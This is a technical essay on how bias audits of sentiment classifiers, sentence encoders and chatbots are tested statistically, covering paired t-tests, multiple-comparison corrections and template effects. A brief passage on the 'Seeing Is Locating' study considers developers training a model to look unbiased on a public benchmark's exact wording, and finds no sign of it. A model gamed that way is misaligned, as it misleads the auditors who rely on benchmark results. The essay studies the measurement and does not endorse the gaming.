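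### Eleven templates and 1,584 gender pairs

The second test set was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 short English sentences that Kiritchenko and Mohammad built from eleven templates. Seven templates have slots for a person and an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The other four have only a slot for a person, as in "I talked to my uncle yesterday".

Sixty expressions can fill the person slot. Ten are female phrases such as "my daughter", ten are their male counterparts, and 40 are first names. Twenty of the names are associated with African Americans (Latoya, Jamel) and 20 with European Americans (Katie, Josh), with ten female and ten male names in each group. Each of the seven emotional templates can take any of 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Adding the four templates without emotion words gives 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 sentence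 frames, and combining these with the 60 person expressions gives 144 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

For gender, each frame gives eleven pairs of scores. Ten compare a female phrase with its male counterpart, and the eleventh compares the average score over the 20 female names with the average over the 20 male names. The 144 frames therefore give 1,584 pairs. For race, each frame gives one pair, the average over the 20 African American names and the average over the 20 European American names, so there are 144 pairs. Every sentence mentions a person, so the corpus has no structural zeros.

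Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran a paired t-test on each system's gender pairs and another on its race pairs. They treated the 438 tests across 219 systems as one family and rejected a null hypothesis only if its p-value fell below 0.05/438, or 0.000114. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.86 standard errors.

### Sorting the systems into three groups

The tests sort the systems into three groups: those with no significant difference, those with a significant difference in one direction, and those with a significant difference in the other. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report the group sizes for each of the five qualities, and the totals are as follows.

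| Test | Pairs | Not significant | Significant, one direction | Significant, other direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, all sentences | 1,584 | 52 | 98 score female higher | 69 score male higher |
| Race, all sentences | 144 | 33 | 103 score African American higher | 83 score European American higher |
| Gender, no emotion words | 44 | 190 | 21 score female higher | 8 score male higher |

On all sentences, 167 systems (76%) had a significant gender difference and 186 (85%) had a significant race difference. The direction of these differences depended on what the systems predicted. Of the 45 systems that predicted joy, 25 scored female versions higher and 8 scored male versions higher. Of the 46 that predicted fear, 12 scored female versions higher and 23 scored male versions higher. On anger, fear and sadness, 92 of 138 systems gave higher scores to sentences with African American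 names, while on joy and valence, 59 of 81 gave higher scores to sentences with European American names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that these tendencies match common stereotypes.

The choice of correction has little effect on these totals. If no system had been biased and the p-values were valid, about 22 of the 438 tests would have been significant at 0.05 by chance, but the study found 353 after correction. Holm's method would have raised the threshold for the next p-value from 0.000114 to 0.05/85, or 0.0006, and might have added a few more. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have counted every p-value up to at least 0.05 × 353/438, or 0.040, as significant. That is almost the same as no correction, as is typical of false discovery rate control when most null hypotheses in a family are false.

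Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that race bias is more widespread than gender bias in these systems. The way they built the pairs may explain part of this. Most gender pairs compare two single sentences, so the difference includes the quirks of particular phrases. Each race pair compares two averages over 20 names, which reduces the effect of such quirks. The race differences are smaller (the group averages for significant systems never exceed 0.012), but they have the same sign more often, which is enough for a t-test to find them significant.

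### Fewer pairs, fewer "biased" systems

The last row of the table comes from a separate analysis of the four templates without emotion words. These templates give 4 × 11 = 44 gender pairs, and 190 of the 219 systems show no significant difference on them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad mention no other threshold for this analysis, so they presumably used the same correction.

Across all systems, none of the ten average score differences is smaller in size on the 44 pairs than on the full 1,584, and several are larger. The study reports two averages for each quality, one over the pairs where the female version scored higher and one over the pairs where it scored lower. On valence, the average where the female version scored higher rises from 0.020 to 0.025. Kiritchenko and Mohammad infer that gendered words may affect neutral sentences more, and they note that a test on 44 pairs is less powerful.

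A result is significant when the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences exceeds the critical value divided by √n. A higher critical value or a smaller n therefore makes the test less powerful.

| Pairs | Smallest significant ratio, no correction | Smallest significant ratio, Bonferroni for 438 tests | Share of pairs in the favoured direction at the corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|
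| 1,584 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 54% |
| 144 | 0.165 | 0.331 | 63% |
| 44 | 0.304 | 0.640 | 74% |

The last column gives the split of sign counts that each ratio would produce if the differences were normally distributed. With 1,584 pairs, a system that scores the female version higher in about 853 pairs and the male version higher in 731 is at the threshold of significance after correction for 438 tests. With 44 pairs, the threshold is a split of about 33 to 11.

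Correcting for 438 tests roughly doubles the smallest detectable ratio, while cutting the pairs from 1,584 to 44 raises it more than sixfold. Without the correction, 44 pairs would still require a ratio of 0.304, three times the ratio required with all 1,584 pairs and the correction.

At least 138 systems showed a significant gender difference on the full corpus but not on the 44 pairs. If each of these systems had about the same ratio on both sets, that ratio was between 0.097 and 0.64. The published averages are not enough to check this assumption, and the presence of an emotion word may also change how consistently a system reacts to gender. Still, the 190 nonsignificant results on the 44 pairs are not evidence that these systems treat men and women alike in neutral sentences.

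### Why the systems without a significant difference moved more

For each group, the study's table of gender results gives the average difference over pairs where the female version scored higher and the average difference over pairs where the male version scored higher.

| Quality | Not significant | Female significantly higher | Male significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.042 / −0.043 | +0.019 / −0.014 | +0.010 / −0.017 |
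| Fear | +0.041 / −0.043 | +0.019 / −0.014 | +0.015 / −0.025 |
| Joy | +0.048 / −0.049 | +0.024 / −0.016 | +0.008 / −0.016 |
| Sadness | +0.040 / −0.042 | +0.023 / −0.016 | +0.011 / −0.018 |
| Valence | +0.020 / −0.018 | +0.023 / −0.013 | +0.012 / −0.014 |

On anger, the systems with no significant gender difference changed their scores by about 0.042 when the gender changed, more than twice as much as the systems that gave female versions significantly higher scores. The systems with no significant difference also changed their scores more on fear, joy and sadness, though the gap is sometimes smaller.

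This happens because the t-test checks whether the mean difference is zero, and differences in opposite directions cancel out. Take two invented systems and 1,584 pairs. The first raises the score by 0.04 for the female version in half of the pairs and lowers it by 0.04 in the other half. Its mean difference and t are both zero, so it counts as not significant. The second changes its score by only 0.002 in each pair, a twentieth as much, upwards in 950 pairs and downwards in 634. Its mean difference is 0.0004 and its t is 8.1, far above the significance threshold under any correction in this report.

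Valence is the exception, because the scores of its five systems without a significant difference did not change more than those of the others. The three such systems on the race test for valence had averages of only 0.001 and −0.002, so they scored the two sets of names almost alike. A group of systems without significant differences can therefore contain both systems that hardly react and systems that react strongly in both directions. The mean absolute difference can separate these two kinds of system, which the p-value can't do.

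Kiritchenko and Mohammad observe that most systems without a significant gender difference did badly on the actual tweets, and conclude that the share of biased systems is even higher among the good ones. The higher share may also be due to spread. Many of the best systems had a smaller gap between their largest and smallest sample differences, and a mean difference of a given size is easier to detect when the spread is small. A system with more variable differences can have the same mean difference and not be labelled biased.

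### What "75% to 86%" means

Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that 75% to 86% of the systems "consistently marked sentences of one gender higher than another". The figure is 75% for the four emotions and 86% for valence. If the p-values are valid, the correction makes it unlikely that any of these systems is a false positive, so most of the systems have a nonzero average gender difference on sentences like these.

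The word "consistently" overstates what the test shows. The tables don't include sign counts, so they don't show how often a system favoured one gender. A typical anger system in the group that favours female versions has an average difference of +0.019 across the pairs where the female version scored higher and −0.014 across the pairs where the male version did. If three quarters of its pairs favoured the female version, its mean difference would be about 0.011. If the pairs split evenly, the mean would be 0.0025, which would probably still be significant with 1,584 pairs, even though the system didn't favour the female version in most of them.

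The percentage also doesn't show how large the differences are. For the systems with significant differences, the average differences in the study were 0.03 or less, or at most 3% of the scale. Those averages cover only the pairs that moved in one direction, so the net difference is smaller still. The largest difference on a single pair was 0.34, and the gap between a system's largest and smallest differences reached 0.57. A system can therefore show little bias on average and still score a sentence about a woman very differently from the same sentence about a man.

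The effect on people depends on how a system is used. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the example of a customer support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. If such a system acts on every anger score above some cutoff, the rough estimate used for the film reviews gives about 42 discordant pairs in 1,000 for the average system without a significant difference, and between 14 and 19 for the average system that significantly favours female versions. The supposedly unbiased group does worse by this count, but the other group's bias would add up in one direction, which matters to anyone concerned with how women as a group are treated.

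The paper calls the average differences "somewhat small" and leaves their effect on applications for further study. It also notes that a longer text may contain several gendered words, whose effects could accumulate.

### One phrase pair counted 144 times

The t-test treats the 1,584 pairs as independent, but they are not, because each of the eleven person pairs appears in all 144 frames.

Suppose a system ignores gender entirely, except that it scores "my girlfriend" 0.02 higher than "my boyfriend" in every frame. It then has 144 positive differences and 1,440 zeros. The mean is 0.0018, the standard deviation is 0.0057 and t is 12.6, so the study would classify the system as favouring female versions. Averaging the differences for each person pair first leaves eleven values, one of 0.02 and ten of zero. Their t statistic is exactly 1.0, which is far from significant. Both t statistics would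 be the same if the score difference were 0.0002.

A Bonferroni correction does not fix this, because the p-value itself is wrong. The p-value for t = 12.6 would stay significant even after correcting for trillions of tests. How much this affects the results for real systems depends on how much their responses vary between phrases, which the published summaries don't show.

The race test has the same weakness because all 144 pairs use the same 40 names. A significant result means that the gap between these two sets of 20 names recurs from sentence to sentence, but different names might give a different gap. "Ebony" and "Jasmine" are also ordinary words, and rare names may behave differently from common ones for reasons that have little to do with race. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search systems, found that names that a model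 splits into several pieces are concentrated among its Asian, Black and Hispanic names, which partly confounds race with spelling.

One remedy is to treat the templates as a sample from a larger set. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, do this for masked language models, which predict missing words. They fit a mixed model, a regression in which each template and each trait word can have its own baseline. They also require a minimum effect size: if gender explains less than 1% of the variation in scores, they call the model unbiased even when the difference is significant. Of 36 gender scores for four smaller models, 29 were significant, but every effect was small at most. Both ALBERT models were unbiased by this standard. Fine-tuned ALBERT classifiers had the largest biases in Jentzsch and Turan's tests on film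 reviews, but the results don't contradict each other because the two studies measure different things.

For paired sentences, the model would have to let the gender effect vary between templates or phrases, since this variation causes the problem in the "girlfriend" example. A separate baseline for each template is not enough, because it shifts the male and female sentences by the same amount and cancels out of their difference.

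*Framing the Narrative* (2026) had language models answer up to 116 survey questions about each of 2,700 invented biographies, then recomputed the significance of each demographic effect with standard errors that allow for the dependence created by repeated questions and biographies. The large effects remained significant, but several of the small race and age effects did not.

### Other wordings, other verdicts

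Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) examined the corpus in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. They could not get the 219 competition entries, so they trained one RoBERTa classifier on the competition's valence data and tested it on the seven emotional templates, using the same paired t-test for each. The classifier scored male versions significantly higher on six templates and showed no significant difference on the other. They then wrote 40 new versions of the templates, for example changing "The situation makes [person] feel" to "[person] is feeling … due to the situation", and had a group of language-processing experts review them.

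Thirteen of the 40 new versions were classified in a different group from the original. Nine went from favouring male versions to no significant difference, three went from no significant difference to favouring male versions, and one reversed direction. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that bias measurements from templates are brittle.

The 13 changes in 40 are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Twelve of them were changes between significant and not significant, which a small shift in the mean can cause when a result is near the threshold. Some rewordings also altered the content, for example by replacing "feels angry" with a sentence about dealing with an annoying situation. Still, if sorting by significance is this unstable for one classifier, eleven different templates would probably have changed the sizes of the three groups in the 2018 study.

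*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) repeated the check on two current models that rate places, including GPT-6 Luna. Developers might have trained a model to look unbiased on a published benchmark, in which case its bias would be weakest under the benchmark's exact wording. Four alternative versions of the prompt gave no sign of this for either model. Rewording mostly changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. Reversing the rating scale raised its refusal rate on one question from 10% to 61%. The 2018 teams could not have tuned their systems to the Equity Evaluation Corpus, but later developers could have, because the corpus has been public since then.

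Templates may also inflate effect sizes. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how far apart language models' internal representations place sentences about different groups. The separation fell by about half or more when a model first rewrote the template sentences in more natural wording, for example from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in one model. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, bias scores for politicians, companies and countries from synthetic sentences correlated strongly with scores from real benchmarks across 16 models. The two findings are compatible, because the correlation can be high even if every synthetic effect is twice as large as it should be. Template sentences may therefore be good enough for ranking even if they overestimate or underestimate effect sizes.

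Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, found that models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than sentences about other groups. They suspect this is an artefact, because American writers rarely state that someone is White, which makes a phrase like "a White cartoonist" unusual. The Equity Evaluation Corpus avoids such phrases by signalling race through names, but the 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* repeats the more general concern that the corpus's sentences are artificial and poorly represent real text.

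### Later versions of the corpus

Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, wrote versions of the corpus in English, Spanish and Arabic and tested five kinds of model. They fitted a regression to all the sentences in a version and tested coefficients for gender, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The paper reports 300 coefficients, with stars from p = 0.10 downwards, and describes no correction for multiple tests. If no model had any bias, about 30 coefficients would still have at least one star. Some coefficients of 0.002 have three stars. A Bonferroni correction would remove many of the less significant results, but probably not all of the tiny effects, because the regression treats a large number of sentences as independent.

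*Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) adapts the test to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German, using classifiers that give labels from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Besides the mean and variance of the differences, it includes a grid showing how often each label for the privileged group became each other label for the minority group. A German classifier without pretraining moved some sentences from "very positive" to "very negative" when the person changed. The pretrained German model made milder changes, and more of them went in the opposite direction, which lowered its average bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also shade a band of 3% of the range around zero on their charts, which works like a region of practical equivalence. They call the choice arbitrary and warn that differences inside the band may still be unacceptable. A classifier at the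 edge of the band could be making the largest possible error in three of every 100 pairs, or one-step errors in 12 of every 100.

Researchers have also tested large language models on the original corpus. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reports the average emotional intensity for each word and gender. For nine anger words, a model with 1.1 billion parameters gave male versions the higher score six times and female versions three times, while a model with 8 billion gave female versions the higher score seven times. The models picked their answers partly at random, so some of these differences would change in a second run.

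Researchers still use the 2018 design, now on a larger scale. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 models rated pairs of short biographies that differed only in a name. The researchers used 200 names instead of 40, so the results depend less on a few of them, and ran 2,964 t-tests with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

### Comparing a change of gender with a paraphrase

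All of these tests check whether the difference between two versions is zero. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that zero is the wrong standard, because language models react to almost any change in a text. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence.

Yang and colleagues test whether changing gender has a larger effect than a paraphrase that alters about as many words. On a set of medical cases where earlier researchers had reported sensitivity to gender and style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant after a Bonferroni correction within groups of 12, and none of the five concerned gender. But the set has only 100 cases. The t-test they used for most of the sensitive measures can detect a mean-to-spread ratio of about 0.27 at the smallest, so it could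 easily have missed moderate effects. They acknowledge the limited power.

This objection applies less to the 2018 t-test than to a count of changed answers. If a system reacts at random to any new word, its scores will rise about as often as they fall, and the changes will cancel out in the mean. They will not cancel out if the same reaction to one phrase repeats in 144 frames. Comparing "my girlfriend" with other words for the same person would reveal this problem, but paraphrasing the frame would not.

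With more data, Yang and colleagues found a small but consistent gender bias. They asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender altered the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, a difference they call practically negligible although it was significant at p < 0.001. Making the person female lowered the model's log-odds for "professor" (a measure of how strongly it prefers that answer) by about half a unit. This shift had a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰, but it rarely changed an answer because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20.

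## Which tests belong to one family: sentence encoders and 720 persona comparisons

Kiritchenko and Mohammad treated all 438 tests as one family, which mattered little because most of their results cleared any threshold by a wide margin. When the evidence is weaker, the choice of family can determine which results are significant. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, corrected over every comparison they ran. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, ran 720 tests and corrected within groups of six or fewer.

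### An association test for sentence encoders

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Sentences with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. May and colleagues tested seven encoders, including BERT and CBoW, which averages word vectors.

Each test needs two sets of names and two sets of words. In the career test, X is a set of male names, Y a set of female names, A a set of career words and B a set of family words. Each name w gets a score for how much closer it is to career than to family:

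s(w) = mean cosine with A − mean cosine with B

The test statistic is the sum of the scores over X minus the sum over Y. To get the p-value, May and colleagues divided the same names into two new sets of equal size in every possible way, and took the share of divisions whose statistic was at least as large as the real one. When there were more than 100,000 divisions, they drew 99,999 at random and counted one more as if it had matched, so no p-value could be below 0.00001. The effect size is standardised:

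d = (mean score over X − mean score over Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

The test is one-sided, so an association in the unexpected direction can never be significant. One of ELMo's effect sizes is −0.90, larger in magnitude than many of the significant ones.

May and colleagues ran most tests twice, once on single words and once on sentences with as little content as possible, such as "This is Katie." They also tested two stereotypes that are harder to capture in single words, the angry black woman and the "double bind", in which people see a woman in a typically male job as less competent or less likable than a man. Some double-bind sentences mention the job, as in "Amy is an engineer."

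The sentence-encoder study used a significance level of 0.01 and applied Holm's stepwise version of the Bonferroni correction to every row of its results file, including many tests that don't appear in the paper. Its main table shows 14 tests on each of seven encoders, or 98 comparisons.

| Version of the test | Comparisons | Significant at 0.01 | Still significant after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 42 | 19 | 8 |
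| Sentences with little content | 42 | 23 | 19 |
| Sentences about an engineer | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 98 | 45 | 27 |

Of the 27 results that remain significant after correction, 11 show only that an encoder associates flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The other 16 concern people, and none of them comes from ELMo, GPT or BERT.

### The largest effect in the table fails

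The largest effect size among the 98 is 1.84, for the encoder GenSen on the career test with single words. It is significant at 0.01 before correction but not after. ELMo's smaller effect of 0.42 on flowers and insects is still significant after correction.

The career test has eight male and eight female names, and there are 12,870 ways to divide 16 names into two sets of eight. With 16 names, d cannot exceed about 1.94, and a value above about 1.81 is possible only if every male name scores higher than every female name. GenSen therefore separated the names perfectly, and its p-value is 1/12,870, or 0.000078, the smallest this test can give.

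Holm's procedure rejects a hypothesis with a p-value of 0.000078 at the 0.01 level only if at most 128 hypotheses remain in the sorted list. GenSen's result failed, so at least 129 remained when the procedure stopped. At least 27 had already passed, so the family had at least 156 members. It was probably much larger, because the appendix describes 14 model configurations and more than 40 tests. With about 600 comparisons, Holm's first threshold is 0.000017, and no test of eight names against eight can produce a p-value that small.

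If the family had been the 98 comparisons in the printed table, the first threshold would have been 0.0001 and GenSen's career result would have passed. If the family had been only the seven encoders on this test, the first threshold would have been 0.0014.

Testing sentences instead of single words avoids the limit without adding much evidence. May and colleagues put each name into eight templates, which turns eight names into 64 sentences and makes the number of possible divisions far larger. On the double-bind test for competence, GenSen's effect falls from 1.49 with single words to 0.83 with sentences, but only the smaller effect is significant after correction. CBoW shows the same pattern, with effects of 1.62 and 0.79. These are the only two double-bind results in the table that remain significant after correction. The shuffling treats the eight sentences about Amy as independent, much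 as the t-test on the Equity Evaluation Corpus counted one phrase pair 144 times. If the shuffling kept each name's sentences together, there would again be only 12,870 divisions, and neither result would be significant after correction.

May and colleagues doubted their own test for other reasons. BERT's p-value for associating men with maths and women with art was 0.00001, but its p-value for associating men with science and women with art was 0.14, although the two pairs express nearly the same contrast. They warn against using the number of significant associations as a measure of bias, or treating a lack of them as a lack of bias.

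### Five significant results in 720

In their first experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues told a chatbot "You are a female" or "You are a migrant", then gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. They used 100 questions from each of 18 subjects and tested four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B.

They compared personas in pairs within three groups. Sex has one pair, ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White) has six, and migrant type (expatriate, migrant, refugee) has three. Ten pairs, four models and 18 subjects make 720 comparisons. For each comparison they ran a McNemar test, which uses only the questions that the model got right under one persona and wrong under the other (the discordant pairs). Five differences were significant before correction. Two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction within each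 persona group, which multiplies each p-value by the number of pairs in the group.

About 36 of the 720 tests would have been significant at the 5% level by chance. The corrected tests form 216 separate families, which at 5% each would have produced about 11 false positives. The observed counts, five and two, are far lower than chance would produce.

A stricter significance level probably doesn't explain this. The paper doesn't state its level, but it was presumably the usual 0.05. In the exact version of McNemar's test, the smallest result significant at the 0.01 level is eight discordant questions, all in the same direction, so the two scores must differ by at least eight questions. Only two of the 720 pairs differ by that much, so five results could not have been significant at 0.01.

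The better explanation is that there were very few discordant questions. With so few, even a completely one-sided split would not be statistically significant.

| Discordant questions | Mildest split significant at 0.05 | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0% |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 4.1% |

At the 0.05 level, the scores must differ by at least six questions. Only 15 of the 720 pairs do, 12 for Claude and three for GPT-4o Mini. The other 705 tests could not have been significant. (A common approximate version of the test, with a continuity correction, also needs a gap of six. Without that correction, a gap of four can be enough. Sorokovikova and colleagues don't name the version they used.)

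The paper gives scores but not the number of discordant questions, which can be roughly estimated. If chance decides which persona gets each discordant question right, the average squared difference between two scores equals the average number of discordant questions. The last column below applies this to the female and male personas, and the other columns compare their scores over the 18 subjects.

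| Model | Subjects where female scored higher | Same score | Subjects where male scored higher | Net questions for female, out of 1,800 | Estimated discordant questions per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 3 | 7 | +1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 8 | 5 | 5 | +7 | 3.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2 | 6 | 10 | −18 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 7 | 8 | 3 | +6 | 0.9 |

For three of the four models, the typical test had fewer than the six discordant questions it needs. A real bias would push the estimates up, so they are more likely too high than too low.

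Mixtral scored higher as a male than as a female in ten subjects and lower in two, a pattern that the 720 tests could not detect (sign test, p = 0.039). This is weak evidence, because it is the most lopsided result of four models and would not survive a correction for four tests. A single test per model on all 1,800 questions would have been a much better check for a consistent preference than 18 tests on 100 questions each. Sorokovikova and colleagues reasonably conclude that the results don't support a claim of "directional" bias, but their design would have missed a small one.

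### Other measures in the same study

In a second experiment, the user stated a persona and an answer, and the model judged whether the answer was correct. More of the male-female differences were significant than in the first experiment. In each of these significant cases, the model accepted the female user's answer more often, even when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, the researchers asked what salary a job applicant should request and collected 30 replies for each combination of persona, field and seniority. They compared the replies with Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. Of 400 pairs, 111 differed significantly, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the 5% level. The suggested salaries were often lower for women, people of colour and refugees. The researchers then built two combined personas based on the highest and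 lowest average salaries. The "Male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than the "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

Sorokovikova and colleagues conclude that a pay gap reveals bias better than a knowledge test. They are probably right that personas matter more for salary advice, but the shares of significant results (0.7% and 27.8%) exaggerate the contrast. Most of the knowledge tests could not have been significant, while 30 replies to the same prompt are enough to detect quite a small shift. They also propose measuring bias by the share of significant pairs. Unlike the gap in dollars, that share would rise with the number of replies, which is one reason to take seriously May and colleagues' warning about such counts.

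### Everything tested, or one question at a time

Correcting for every test gives the broadest protection, and in May and colleagues' results file it limits the chance of any false positive to 1%. They had good reason to correct this broadly. Their main table shows only the tests with names, because these were significant more often than the tests with group terms such as "woman". The 98 printed comparisons were therefore selected by their results, and a correction for only those 98 would have been too lenient.

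The drawback is that adding tests on other encoders makes the significance threshold for GenSen stricter. Results for three extra versions of BERT matter little to someone who wants to know whether GenSen associates men with careers.

Sorokovikova and colleagues defined the family more narrowly, correcting within persona groups because they did not aim to compare across them. This is reasonable for one model and one subject, but they repeated the procedure 72 times. In an additional check with Llama 3.1 8B, they report one significant difference "both before and after the Bonferroni correction". It is between the female and male personas, the only pair in their group, so the correction did not change the p-value. For the same reason, they made no correction in the answer-grading experiment, although they tested several models on both correct and incorrect answers.

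With a correction over all 720 tests, a significant difference would have required at least 15 discordant questions, all in the same direction. The largest gap between two scores in the study is 11 questions, so no result would have been significant. The number of significant results is five, two or zero, depending on which tests are treated as one family.

Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) propose in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* that researchers should adjust if and only if they put more emphasis on some results because of their small p-values. The family is the set of tests from which they pick those results. In their example, a company tests three doses of a drug, finds a significant effect for one and proposes to market that dose. The rule requires a correction, even if the company argues that it tested three separate hypotheses, because the p-value decided which dose it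 promoted.

By this rule, Sorokovikova and colleagues needed no correction for their main conclusion, which rests on the 720 tests as a whole. They only needed to compare their five significant results with the 36 expected by chance. Anyone who reports one of those five as a finding needs to correct for all 720 tests. May and colleagues discuss the associations that passed, so their wide family of tests is appropriate.

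Hoffmann and colleagues concede that emphasis is a matter of degree and that researchers can deceive themselves about what they planned to emphasize. Readers also make their own selections, so Hoffmann and colleagues suggest printing raw and adjusted p-values together. May and colleagues' results file gives the uncorrected p-value, effect size and set sizes for every test, so readers can apply a correction for any family they choose. Sorokovikova and colleagues print scores and mark the significant ones, which doesn't give readers enough information to apply their own correction.

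### The case against adjusting at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis", the assumption that chance is the first explanation for everything observed, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Corrections reduce false positives only by missing more real effects, and Rothman thought scientists should not penalise themselves for following leads that may turn out to be wrong.

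In May and colleagues' table, 45 of the 98 results were significant at 0.01 before correction. If all 98 null hypotheses had been true, only about one would have been significant. Nearly all of the 45 are therefore probably real, unless the p-values are wrong, as they may be for the sentence tests. Holm's correction removed 18 of the 45, and probably only one or two of those were false positives.

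Thomas Perneger, also an epidemiologist, objected in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998) that these adjustments make the interpretation of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. GenSen's perfect separation of 16 names is significant in a family of 98 tests but not in a family of 600. Perneger proposed that researchers instead describe which tests they ran and why.

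Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies to both. A correction's guarantee holds when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so it doesn't require the universal null hypothesis. Without a correction, two true null hypotheses are enough to roughly double the chance of a false positive. Each rejected hypothesis is also a finding of its own, which answers Perneger's claim that a correction leaves the researcher unable to tell which results are real. Frane also responds to the complaint that families are arbitrary and might as well include every test in a researcher's career. He says the choice is somewhat subjective but no more arbitrary than the choice of a sample size, and that treating every test in isolation is also an extreme choice.

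Frane's remedy for missed effects is a larger sample, which would suit the career test. With 15 names on each side instead of eight, there would be more than 150 million ways to divide the names into two equal groups, and the p-value could fall below any threshold the study used. Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate. Applied to the 98 printed comparisons at a rate of 0.01, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have counted every p-value up to at least 0.0028 as significant, including GenSen's.

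In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014), Rothman later allowed that adjustment would make sense for scientists who studied random numbers, and wrote that researchers should first judge how close their data come to that case. The persona scores come close, as the female and male personas differed by one question in 1,800 for Claude. A correction is therefore defensible there even by Rothman's standard. Frane disagrees with this reasoning because he thinks the correction follows from the number of tests, not from how sceptical one is about the subject.

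Frane does not settle what to do when there is too little data, though. The persona tests missed any small effect even before correction, and dropping the correction would have raised the number of significant results only from two to five.

### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, reject the usual framing for a different reason. Like Benavoli and colleagues, they rarely believe a true effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the sign of an effect wrong (a Type S error) or badly misjudging its size (Type M). They propose a multilevel model, which treats the effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates them together.

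Such a model pulls each estimate toward the average, and pulls noisy estimates hardest. In the simplest case, with standard error σ and true effects that vary around their mean with standard deviation τ, the estimate keeps this share of its distance from the mean:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Across the 18 subjects, Claude's female-male differences average almost zero, and their average square is 9.3. If eight questions per subject were discordant, chance alone would give a variance of about 8, leaving 1.3 for real differences between subjects. Shrinkage would then keep 1.3/9.3, or 14%, of each estimate. The female persona's six-question lead in mathematics and the male persona's six-question lead in philosophy would both shrink to less than one question. A Bonferroni correction would have left both estimates at six and widened the intervals around them.

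Shrinkage also reduces the number of significant comparisons. A simulation in the paper's 2009 preprint uses eight schools whose true effects vary much less than the estimates do. Ordinary tests of all 28 pairs found at least one significant difference in 47% of the runs, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, these figures were 5% and 89%. When the effects are clearly real, the multilevel model can find more of them significant than Bonferroni does. In an analysis of an infant health programme at eight sites, split by birthweight, four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, but none of the multilevel intervals did.

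The method's probabilities are right only if the prior distribution and the data model are correct, which Gelman's blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) assumes. The effects must also be similar enough to treat as draws from one distribution. That is plausible for 18 school subjects but doubtful for May and colleagues' table, where there is no reason to pull an encoder's score for racial stereotypes toward its score for flowers. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that they would not treat 120 combinations of sex, race, treatment and outcome as interchangeable, but they point out that classical corrections also treat all comparisons alike.

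A multilevel model also shrinks only the effects it pools. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, made no correction for multiple tests on the grounds that its models already handled multiplicity. Those models pooled effects for participants and for the scientific conclusions they rated. Pooling these effects steadies the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but it does not pull the comparisons between groups toward one another unless the model pools those too.

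Gelman and colleagues themselves accept a Bonferroni correction in one case, a study that claimed, with a p-value of 0.015, that very attractive parents have more daughters. They count 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made with the same data, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025. Sex ratios hardly vary between groups, so the null hypothesis is nearly true and the usual worry about false positives applies. The persona experiment on MMLU is similar, in that its null hypothesis is also close to true.

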